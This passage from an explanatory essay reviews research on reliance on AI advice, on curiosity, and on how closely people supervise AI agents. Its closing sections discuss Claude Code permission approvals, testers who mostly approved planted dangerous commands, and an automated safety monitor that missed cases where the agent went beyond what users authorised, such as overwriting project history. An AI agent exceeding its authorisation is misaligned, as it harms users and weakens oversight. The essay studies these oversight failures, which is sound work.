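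The survey relies on people's reports of their own thinking, which the cockpit interviews showed can be badly wrong. The survey also cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to check less, because both could depend on the task. The confidence may also be justified. If the AI is excellent at correcting grammar and poor at labour law, someone who checks only its legal claims is relying on it appropriately, and her answers would fit the pattern that Lee and colleagues found. They would have needed to know which outputs were wrong to tell good judgement from carelessness.

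### The case for deferring

The case for following an assistant's advice is stronger than reports of these experiments often suggest. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will improve the results of almost anyone who is right 68% of the time. If users can't tell which tenth of its answers are wrong, they risk replacing a right answer with a wrong one whenever they overrule it. Following it every time gives 90% accuracy, which is higher than the applicant in the first worked example achieved by using her own judgement.

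Checking takes time too. Suppose a wrong answer would cost L, and a check costs c and catches an error with probability d. The check pays for itself when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

If the assistant is right 90% of the time and a check catches half its errors, a check is worth up to 5% of what a mistake would cost. For a clause that could cost the applicant $10,000 in lost earnings, that is $500, enough for an hour or so with a lawyer. For a restaurant recommendation that might waste $40, it is $2, so she probably shouldn't bother checking. At 99% accuracy, the figures fall to $50 and 20 cents. The workers who told Lee and colleagues that they did not scrutinise trivial tasks may have been judging this trade-off roughly correctly.

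On this view, participants were following a good habit in experiments that researchers had designed to make it fail. Most had no reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong at least half the time, and those who received no feedback had little chance to find out.

This defence holds for much everyday use, but it depends on people having a fair idea of how likely the assistant is to be right about the question in front of them. An assistant's accuracy varies a great deal between subjects, and a user who has seen it do well on one may trust it too much on another. The film questions are an extreme case. Users' confidence should fall when the answers get worse, but in Shaw and Nave's experiments it hardly did. Money and feedback also doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, so without them people had been missing errors they could have caught. That was a reasonable way to save effort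 when nothing was at stake, but it would be less reasonable when the question concerned a contract.

### Good advice that people ignore

In several trials, people working with an excellent AI scored well below the AI alone. Overreliance can't fully explain this, because people who simply accepted the AI's answers would score about as well as it does. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

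The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan found a large benefit, but there too the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the benefits seem larger when doctors have training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration. That is plausible, but the two trials also differed in country, cases and how well the doctors did unaided.

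Some of these shortfalls have causes other than doctors rejecting correct advice. A doctor who types in half the symptoms may get a worse answer than a researcher who gives the model the whole case, and some doctors may barely have used the model. Written cases also favour the model, since someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include.

People can also give up on a good adviser too quickly. *Generative AI in Action* cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing them make minor mistakes. Seeing a mistake lowers both a and b in the formula, which does more harm than good when the algorithm is the better judge.

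An experiment from October 2026 found that people can come to accept less AI advice even when the AI makes no mistakes. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of it as the decisions went on. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they cannot have been reacting to errors. The researchers think that people with firm opinions get tired of reconciling them with someone else's. In support of this, the decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some of the decisions.

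Wolczynski and colleagues also review earlier research in which experts tended to underuse good advice and novices to overuse bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore a correct AI diagnosis when it contradicted their own first impression. Confidence in their own judgement can protect people from an AI's mistakes, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. This complicates the link that Lee and colleagues found between self-confidence and critical thinking, because specialists would sincerely have reported thinking critically whether the diagnosis they overruled was right or wrong.

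## Whether ready answers reduce curiosity

Even an assistant that never made mistakes could affect curiosity. Suppose the applicant learns in ten seconds that a twelve-month ban is unusual for a junior post. She may then ask why the law allows such bans at all, or she may close the window and think about something else. The best-known theory of curiosity gives reasons to expect either response.

### Noticing a gap

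In *Curiosity and Metacognition*, a review of research on curiosity and learning, Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe George Loewenstein's 1994 account of curiosity as a feeling of deprivation. The feeling arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. It pushes them to look for the missing information and fades once they have it. Ignorance alone does not produce it. If the applicant has never heard that an employer may have to pay her during a ban, she can't be curious about the amount.

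Curiosity also depends on the size of the gap in a person's knowledge. Desvaux and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which people were least curious about an answer when they had no idea what it was or were already sure they knew it.

Curiosity also depends on whether an answer seems within reach. In a model that Erdemli and colleagues proposed in 2025, people become curious about a gap in their knowledge if it seems relevant, new and manageable. If the gap matters to them but seems unmanageable, they feel anxious and avoid the subject, as many people may do with employment contracts. The model still needs testing, but it fits the finding that curiosity peaks when people feel they are about to learn something.

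### More questions or fewer

The theory gives two reasons to think that an assistant will make people ask more. The assistant makes answers easier to get, so a subject that used to make the applicant anxious becomes manageable. It can also teach her a little about the subject, such as the fact that some employers must pay for a ban, and people who know a little tend to be more curious than those who know nothing.

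The same theory also gives reasons to expect people to ask fewer questions. Someone who searches the web for one thing comes across others, and some of these open new gaps in her knowledge. An assistant answers what she asked, so it may close her original gap before she finds anything that opens another. A confident answer can also make a gap feel closed when it isn't. Desvaux and colleagues add that language models tend to confirm the assumptions in a user's question, which removes some of the surprises that prompt curiosity.

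A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the applicant makes 5 searches and scans 4 pages for each, and one page in ten raises a new question. That gives 5 × 4 × 0.1 = 2 new questions. With an assistant she asks more, because asking is easier. If she makes 12 queries and one answer in ten raises a new question, she ends up with 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 new questions, fewer than before despite making more than twice as many queries.

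The result holds if she reads four pages for every search and an answer is no more likely than a page to raise a question, but changing either assumption can reverse it.

| Assumptions | New questions from searching | New questions from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| One answer in five raises a question | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| She reads only one page per search | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| As above, but she also pursues every new question in the same way | 3.3 | 1.3 |

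The assistant raises more questions overall if more than one answer in six raises a question, or if she makes more than 20 queries. Either is possible. An answer drawn from many sources may mention more that is new to her than any single page does. But a page also contains material unrelated to her question, which is where unexpected questions tend to come from.

The last row assumes that every new question leads to another search. Each search produces 0.4 new questions, so the total is 2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 3.3. For the assistant, it is 1.2 / (1 − 0.1), or about 1.3. Following up questions therefore magnifies small differences in how often an answer raises a new one. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people are more willing to follow up a question when doing so takes ten seconds.

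### Whether tastes change

The calculation also treats the applicant's interests as fixed. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, suggests that they could shift. His framework is theory, and he offers no data for it. He treats asking a question as a choice among four values, which he combines as

V = ψI − λC + τL − φO.

I is the immediate value of reducing uncertainty, and C is the effort, time or attention required. L is the long-term return, which a person gains only by pursuing the further questions that the answer raises. O is the value of leaving the question open for now. For example, a scientist may keep a hypothesis open to run a better experiment, and someone may prefer not to know the result of a genetic test. The Greek letters are weights for how much the person cares about each term.

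A new tool changes C immediately. Monosov proposes that experience may also change the weights over time. Quick answers could act as small, frequent rewards, so that someone who receives many of them gradually comes to care more about immediate resolution and less about long-term return.

Suppose the applicant can pursue a quick question (is twelve months usual?) or a deeper one (why do some countries refuse to enforce these bans?). The quick question has I = 3, C = 1 and L = 1, and the deeper one has I = 2, C = 4 and L = 6. These numbers are again invented, and the example ignores O.

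| Weights on I, C and L | Value of the quick question | Value of the deeper question |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (at first) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.1, 1.1, 0.8 (effort bothers her more) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.1, 0.6, 0.8 (effort bothers her less) | 3.5 | 4.6 |

At first she prefers the deeper question. The second row shows what Monosov calls habituation. Quick answers have made her less tolerant of effort, and she now chooses the quick question. This would resemble the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues suspected in their chatbot users. The third row shows what he calls abundance. Nearly everything she wants to know now takes so little effort to find out that she has effort to spare for the occasional hard question. She still prefers the deeper question, although she cares less about long-term return than she did.

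Monosov states that easier answers don't necessarily reduce curiosity. They might free up time for harder questions or reveal new gaps in knowledge, and of two people who ask the same number of questions in a day, one could become more curious and the other less. This is sensible, but it makes the framework compatible with almost any result. Researchers could test it by giving some people a month of instant answers and then offering everyone a choice between quick questions and slow, open-ended ones.

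### Summaries and links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments on learning from AI summaries, with 10,462 participants in all. In most of the experiments, participants learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a language model such as ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search. Both groups could keep prompting or searching for as long as they liked, according to Melumad's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025).

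People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things, according to *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026). They also put less thought and time into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and varied less from person to person. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET (2025), they found the advice based on language models less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

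Melumad and Yun tested whether the differences arose only because Google showed people more varied information. They allowed 1,979 people one query each and showed them all the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. In another experiment everyone used Google, but some people saw ordinary results and others saw its AI Overview, a summary written by AI. The differences remained in both experiments, so they seem to come at least partly from reading a finished summary instead of putting one together.

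The experiment most relevant to curiosity gave people a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links with its answers. About 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked on even one link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. The ChatGPT users still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary search. Melumad concludes that once people had a summary, they "weren't motivated to dig deeper".

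That may be true, but the click rate is weak evidence for it. People in the Google group had to open pages to learn much, whereas those given a summary already had what the task required. On Loewenstein's account, they stopped because the gap in their knowledge had closed, and the result doesn't suggest that they had become less curious people. The researchers had also chosen the topics, and someone without a garden has little reason to read a second article about tomatoes. As Hedrih points out, participants also received the same pay however good their advice was. Later experiments partly answer this objection, because they used topics that mattered more to the participants and showed the same pattern in their learning.

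The experiments are good evidence that summaries lead people to put in less effort and give thinner advice. They would have been better evidence about curiosity if the researchers had afterwards left people alone with some optional reading and recorded how many opened it.

### Eight days of ChatGPT or Google

In a longer study, *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning, and randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT and half to use Google. The Google group added a code to each search to switch off the AI summaries. Each day for eight days, participants received a broad topic, such as how to eat healthily while travelling, spent at least ten minutes on it, and wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information.

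The researchers left out the first day, when people were getting used to the diary, and sorted the remaining 238 entries by the behaviour they described.

| Behaviour in the diary entry | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Chose information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
| Checked against another source | 3% | 19% |
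| Followed up with a question or link of their own | 37% | 28% |
| Came away with a product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

The groups' browsing differed in the way the pessimistic prediction would suggest. ChatGPT users tended to start with their own height, weight or goals and stay close to them. One asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain, and received a meal plan followed by the offer of a grocery list. A Google user who ran a similar search found a dietitian's explanation of the recommended proportions. The equivalent for the applicant would be to ask why employers use these bans and receive a redrafted clause. She would have what she needed for Friday, but would probably forget her question about employers.

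However, ChatGPT users were somewhat more likely to follow up with a question or link of their own. This is arguably closer to curiosity than browsing, because search results encourage browsing whether or not the person cares about the subject. A chat window has nothing to browse, so any further question has to come from the user or the assistant's suggestions.

These percentages are imprecise. Mittal and colleagues warn readers not to treat the counts as quantitative measurements, and people may not have written down everything they did. The researchers also excluded everyone who dropped out, which left only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group. The 98 ChatGPT entries therefore come from 14 people with seven entries each, so two people could account for all nine entries that mention browsing. The people who stayed may also have differed between the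 groups, although the difference in dropout was not statistically significant.

On a knowledge test at the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points and the Google group 12.86. This difference was not significant either. The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. The Google group did significantly better on two of the nine multiple-choice questions. On one, about reading a nutrition label, 95% of the Google group answered correctly, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label. But the researchers compared the groups on each question without predicting which would differ, so chance could have produced some of these differences.

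### What people do on the open web

In browsing records analyzed by Pew Research Center, Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of cases, less often than users who saw no summary. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since summaries may appear more often for questions that a few sentences can answer.

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used browsing records from a large American panel for 2019 to 2024 to compare people who had started using language models with people who had not yet done so. After people adopted a model, the number of different websites they visited each week rose and stayed higher. Their use of search engines also rose, but only briefly.

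The researchers also collected detailed browsing data from 308 people in 2025 and divided it into sessions, which ended after half an hour without activity. People visited about six different sites in sessions where they used only a language model, compared with about 17 where they used only search and about 21 where they used both. Only about 8% of language-model users' sessions included a language model. So people who visit few sites in a chatbot session may still visit many over a week, and people may use both tools when they have a large or difficult question.

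This is the best evidence against the idea that AI simply reduces exploration, but it can't show that AI increased it, because people don't start using chatbots at random times. Someone who has just begun a new job or degree may take up ChatGPT and visit many new websites for the same reason, and the brief rise in searching around the time of adoption would fit that. The draft is also preliminary, and the panel data stop at the end of 2024, when most people used these tools less than they do now. Visiting more websites may not reflect curiosity either. Gholami and colleagues suggest that people may use the time they save to browse other sites, which could mean learning about a subject or shopping.

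### Measuring the wish to know

Most of this research measures exploration (clicks, sites, browsing) or effort (time spent, length of advice). But people can explore because their tool requires it, or stop exploring while they still want to know more. To find out whether AI weakens the desire to know, researchers have to ask people about it or let them choose freely whether to learn more.

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities in spring 2025. One scale measured "need for understanding", by which they mean an inner drive to make sense of things and find out why a method works rather than just carry it out. This is close to epistemic curiosity, though the questions were about coursework.

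Students who routinely used AI reported less need for understanding. A student whose use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.21 standard deviations lower on this scale, a small effect by the researchers' own standard. The links with reflection (0.66) and critical thinking (0.41) were larger. Need for understanding and critical thinking were almost unrelated among these students, with an estimated correlation of 0.07, which supports treating curiosity and critical evaluation as separate.

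Choudhuri and colleagues describe a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine AI use weakens students' intellectual habits and so leads to more use. Like Gerlich's survey, theirs can't show whether the AI use or the weaker habits came first. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that use affects curiosity, but students who were never curious about why a method works may be more likely to let an AI carry it out. The researchers acknowledge that they report associations, and that students' existing curiosity probably accounts for much of the variation.

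*The calculator analogy* summarises more favourable evidence from four large 2025 meta-analyses of language models in education. They found moderate gains in motivation and learners' autonomy, although in one of them the gains in autonomy were smaller and more fragile than the gains in knowledge. A student can be motivated to finish a course without being curious about its subject, so these results are only slightly more direct evidence about curiosity than click rates are.

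Ready answers might also reduce curiosity by making people less likely to notice gaps in their understanding. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, some of them after getting explanations from a version of ChatGPT. The AI explanations increased their tendency to overestimate their understanding. But in two experiments reported in *Mind or Machine?*, looking things up with a conversational agent, unlike using a search engine, did not raise people's opinion of their own mental abilities. An agent with human characteristics may even have lowered it.

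Both findings can be right. A good explanation may leave the applicant overconfident about the one topic it covered, while asking someone else reminds her that the knowledge wasn't hers. The overconfidence would make her less likely to ask more about that topic. It is hard to guess whether the reminder makes her more curious about other topics or only less sure of herself.

Psychologists can measure curiosity more directly by showing people trivia questions and asking how curious they are about each answer before revealing it, or by letting them choose freely which tasks to explore. The obvious experiment is to randomly give some people an assistant for a while, take it away, and then use these measures on topics that nobody has assigned. Desvaux and colleagues predict that chatbots will often suppress curiosity, but they concede that the research on how language models affect it "remains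 thin" and that much of their argument extrapolates from studies of search, mental effort and learning. They mention preliminary results in which 13- and 14-year-olds who had high confidence in language models often accepted the first answer without exploring further. This is again a finding about exploration, and it could reflect the teenagers' opinion of the tool more than their interest in the subject.

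For now, the evidence that summaries reduce effort is fairly strong, and the evidence on exploration is mixed. There is little reason to be confident either way about curiosity itself. The experiments on vegetable gardens do not show that AI makes people incurious, and the rise in website visits does not rule it out.

### Questions people would not otherwise ask

People leave some questions unasked because they would have to ask another person. A job applicant may not want to tell the employer's lawyer that she doesn't know what "severable" means, or ask a friend the same thing for the third time. She can ask an assistant without embarrassing herself in front of anyone. If embarrassment was holding her back, she may start asking about things she had long wondered about, and each answer may lead to another question.

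It is plausible that people ask more questions when they have an assistant, and this has some indirect support, because people do discourage each other's questions. Desvaux and colleagues describe an experiment by Engel and Randall in which some teachers were supposed to complete a science task and others to help students learn about the subject. Those focused on the task responded more restrictively when students asked questions or tried things out. An assistant does not face this time pressure. But the argument needs its own evidence, since people might mostly be asking an assistant questions they used to ask colleagues, who sometimes bring up things the person had not thought to ask about.

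Designers can also build software that prompts people to ask questions. In one set of studies by Alaimi and colleagues, a digital character showed primary school children a short text, then a hint that pointed to something the text had left out without explaining it. After a passage about living on Mars, for example, the hint might be "using powerful spaceships". The children had to turn the hint into a question. Afterwards they were better at asking such questions on their own. A later study by Abdelghani and colleagues found the same improvement, and found that children also became better at learning about a topic when they explored it by themselves.

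Experts had to write these hints by hand, which limited how many texts the software could cover. Desvaux and colleagues report that hints from a language model have since worked as well as the experts' hints. Language models can therefore point to gaps in knowledge as well as supply ready answers. A physical robot has had a similar effect. In a reading task, children explored more freely and sought out more uncertainty if their robot guessed, showed enthusiasm and suggested new things to explore.

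These studies come closer to measuring curiosity than most of the research on chatbots, because they recorded which questions children asked and what they chose to explore. However, the tasks were short and structured, and writing a good question when a lesson calls for one is partly a matter of skill rather than curiosity. In a later training programme, children became better at telling what they knew from what they didn't, but the improvement had disappeared by a delayed test. It is also unclear whether children keep up the habit of asking questions when nobody has set them a task.

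Ordinary assistants already suggest what to ask next, but an offer to do another task doesn't show the user a gap in her knowledge. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, ChatGPT often ended an answer by offering a meal plan or a grocery list, and some participants found the offers distracting. One wrote that the suggestions kept steering the conversation towards diets when the questions were about science. Only 4% of the ChatGPT group's diary entries described following up a suggestion from the technology, about the same as the 5% in the Google group. For a job applicant asking about a contract, a more useful suggestion might be that the contract doesn't mention what happens if the company makes her redundant.

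## How far people should stay involved when agents act

An agent can act on a mistake before anyone has read it, unlike an assistant that only gives answers for people to act on. If the applicant's agent emails the employer and accepts the twelve-month ban in return for a higher salary, it may be too late to fix the error even if she notices it that evening. She could insist on approving every email first, but then she would have to read them all. People who build and study agents disagree about how much of this checking users should do.

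### The case for staying involved

Only the applicant can say how much she wants the job, and she may not know until the negotiation is under way. When the employer offers to drop either the ban or the clause about training costs, she may only then realise that the training costs worry her more. No agent working from her original instructions could take this into account, because she didn't know it when she wrote them.

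She is also responsible for the contract, because she signs it and the employer will hold her to it whoever negotiated the wording. The workers Lee and colleagues surveyed most often checked AI output because they feared the consequences of a mistake. People who don't have to answer for an action lack that reason to check it.

People also need to understand a situation before they can step into it, and they get much of that understanding by taking part. An applicant who has read every email knows what she has already conceded. If she hasn't read them and steps in at the fortieth, she has to read the first thirty-nine or risk contradicting them. On most days her involvement will look like a waste of time, since the agent would have managed without her. Her involvement matters when something goes wrong, but she can't predict when that will be, and she can't quickly gain the understanding that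 a month of taking part would have given her.

### The case for letting agents work

An agent that stops for permission every few minutes can't work overnight, and its user can't concentrate on anything else while it runs. After each approval, she also needs time to find her place in her own work. If an approval takes ten seconds and finding her place takes another thirty, 200 approvals take up over two hours instead of 33 minutes.

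Reviewers also tire, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may well approve the next without reading it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this rubber-stamping among the open problems for agents whose users mainly approve actions. A check that catches little can be worse than none if people take risks because of it. For example, the applicant might give an agent access to her bank account only because she approves each payment, and then start approving payments without reading them.

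Even an attentive reviewer can do harm if the agent's judgement is better than hers, because she will sometimes overrule it when it is right. A nominal check can also shift blame without adding safety. Green (2021) makes this a central argument of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, contending that such checks protect the officials and companies that chose a faulty system.

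On this view, people should decide what they want, set limits, and judge the result. Engineers can make dangerous actions impossible or reversible, keep backups, and have other software check each step. The applicant would leave the emails to the agent and read the final contract carefully before signing.

Supporters of closer involvement also want her to set the goals and read the contract. They doubt she can judge the result well if she hasn't followed the steps. If the employer offered in the twelfth email to pay her during the ban, and the contract leaves that out, she will notice the omission only if she knows about the email.

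### Levels of automation

Engineers have long treated human involvement as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one course of action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At higher levels, the computer acts first and tells the person afterwards, and at the highest it acts without involving the person at all.

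In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that a single level of automation can't describe a whole system, because designers can automate some parts of a task more than others. They distinguished four parts: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The applicant's agent might collect and compare contracts without asking her, suggest a counteroffer but leave the choice to her, and send the email once she approves. An ordinary assistant can help with the first three parts, and agents add the fourth.

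"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" proposes that designers judge each level of automation first by its effects on the person, including her workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of mistakes. For air traffic control, it favours automating much of the gathering and analysis of information, but having the computer do no more than suggest a course of action when a decision carries high risk.

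Recent schemes for AI agents describe the user's role. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement, and distinguish five levels.

| User's role | What the user does | The applicant's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | She reads the contract and asks for a summary of one clause |
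| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | She writes about the ban while the agent writes about training costs |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but doesn't take over | The agent negotiates and asks her which clause matters most |
| Approver | Signs off important actions and removes obstacles | The agent asks her only before it accepts an offer |
| Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent accepts an offer and she reads about it in a log |

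The name "consultant" can mislead because two schemes use it in nearly opposite ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reproduces a scheme in which the AI is the consultant and takes part only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant when the agent leads and the person advises.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still consult its user at every step. They think the operator's role suits high-stakes expert work and people who are developing a skill, while the approver's role suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions. To measure autonomy, they suggest running an agent alone and then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. This would measure how much involvement the agent needs to finish the task, but not how much the person needs to keep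 understanding it, which is what supporters of involvement worry about.

### Out of the loop

People who have been watching an automated system often struggle to take over when it fails, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with the help of a computer program, which then failed. People who had kept more control before the failure tended to understand the situation better, and those who understood it less well took longer to decide afterwards. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

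Part of the problem is that skills fade, as Bainbridge described, but a person can also lose track of what is happening within an hour, while her skills are intact. The applicant may be an excellent negotiator and still not know where this negotiation stands. Practising on other contracts would maintain her skill, but to know the state of this one she has to take part in it or spend time catching up.

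A plant operator has to respond while the temperature is rising, but a job applicant using an agent can usually pause it and read the log for an hour before answering the employer. Being out of the loop is therefore most dangerous when events move quickly, when an action is irreversible, or when the log is too long to read. The applicant also has to realise that she should pause the agent, and a person who isn't following the work has fewer chances to realise this.

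### Reviewing everything or reviewing the riskiest

Which actions a person reviews can matter more than the total time she spends reviewing. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. Reviewing all 200 at ten seconds each takes about 33 minutes, and if she catches 30% of the harmful actions at that speed, she stops an average of 0.6 a day. She could instead review only the 20 riskiest for a minute each, which takes 20 minutes. If those 20 include an average of 1.6 harmful actions and she catches 80% of them, she stops an average of 1.28 a day, more than twice as many in less time.

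| What she reviews | Minutes | Harmful actions she sees | Share she catches | Harmful actions she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 33 | 2.0 | 30% | 0.60 |
| The 20 riskiest | 20 | 1.6 | 80% | 1.28 |
| The 20 riskiest, less carefully | 20 | 1.6 | 30% | 0.48 |
| 20 at random | 20 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |

The most important assumption is that she, or a program, can tell which actions are risky. In the example, the selected tenth of actions contains 80% of the harmful ones. It would need to contain at least 37.5% of them for her to stop as many as she would by reviewing everything. If it does contain 80%, she would need to catch at least 37.5% of those to do as well, but this is less of a concern, because someone who catches 30% in ten seconds should catch more in a minute.

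Risky actions are easiest to pick out when the danger lies in the type of action, such as deleting a file, sending money or publishing a document. It is harder when a harmful action looks ordinary. An email that politely concedes the employer's main point resembles one that thanks him for his time. In the example, 0.4 harmful actions a day fall outside the 20 she reviews, and they go through however carefully she reads those 20. If the missed actions tend to be the most serious, judging selective review by the number of harmful actions she stops will make it look better than it is.

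### Approving by habit

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests, and argues that many are clicking by reflex. Careful review could also produce a rate this high. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 198 of the 200 actions, or 99%.

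A test with planted dangers is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate of 13.6%, the person who reviews all 200 actions would stop 0.27 harmful ones a day, less than half the number in the example.

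The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Developers guarding their own company's data might do better, as people in Shaw and Nave's experiments did when they had money at stake and received feedback. Some of the decline over a session may also reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked fastest could have reached the most requests. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

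Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands to 89.6%, while still interrupting the user every time.

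Anthropic was making auto mode the default when it published these results, so it had a commercial reason to want them. It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the task.

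An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and warns against using it to replace careful human review of critical systems. The automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At these rates, it would stop about 1.7 of the 2 harmful actions in the example and block a harmless one on most days.

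In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the project's history. Users often know best what they meant, so they might help most by answering a few questions about it. They already seem more willing to object to plans than to individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests, although many of the plan rejections may concern taste rather than safety.

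### Does adding a person improve the result?

The testers added almost nothing to the automated check. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, but not when it was the AI. Results were also worse for tasks that involved making a decision than for tasks that involved creating something.

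The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before agents were in wide use, and AI systems have since become the stronger partner at many more tasks. Where AI is strong, later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the trials with American and Pakistani doctors, language models working alone outscored the doctors who used them. A person may still help, since an average over many experiments covers both good and bad arrangements. But given these results, designers should have to show that a human check improves the outcome rather than assume it does.

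Most of these experiments also gave the person and the machine the same question and scored both against a known answer. The applicant's question has no such answer until she decides what she wants. An agent might predict her choice well, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it should choose for her.

### What users do with experience

Claude Code users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic analysis published in February 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

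Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This explanation is plausible, because automation bias alone would not lead people to interrupt more. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

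A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used an AI system to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The results suggest that users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is roughly the division that supporters of autonomy recommend.

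The same study also offers some evidence for keeping people involved. When a session ran into trouble, users whom the AI rated as experts in the subject reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Knowledge of the problem, such as an accountant's knowledge of bookkeeping rules, mattered more than knowledge of programming. However, the AI rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so people may have looked more expert partly because their sessions went well.

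If this expertise lets people rescue a failing session, it matters how they acquire it. The accountant learned bookkeeping by doing it, and a successor who leaves the books to an agent may not learn it. The study covered only seven months, so it can't show whether that will happen.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). People still direct much of the work around it. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, where "led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the output. Neither figure measures how closely people checked the AI's work, since a person can correct an agent's course by rewriting half of its work or by typing one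 sentence.

### When output outgrows review

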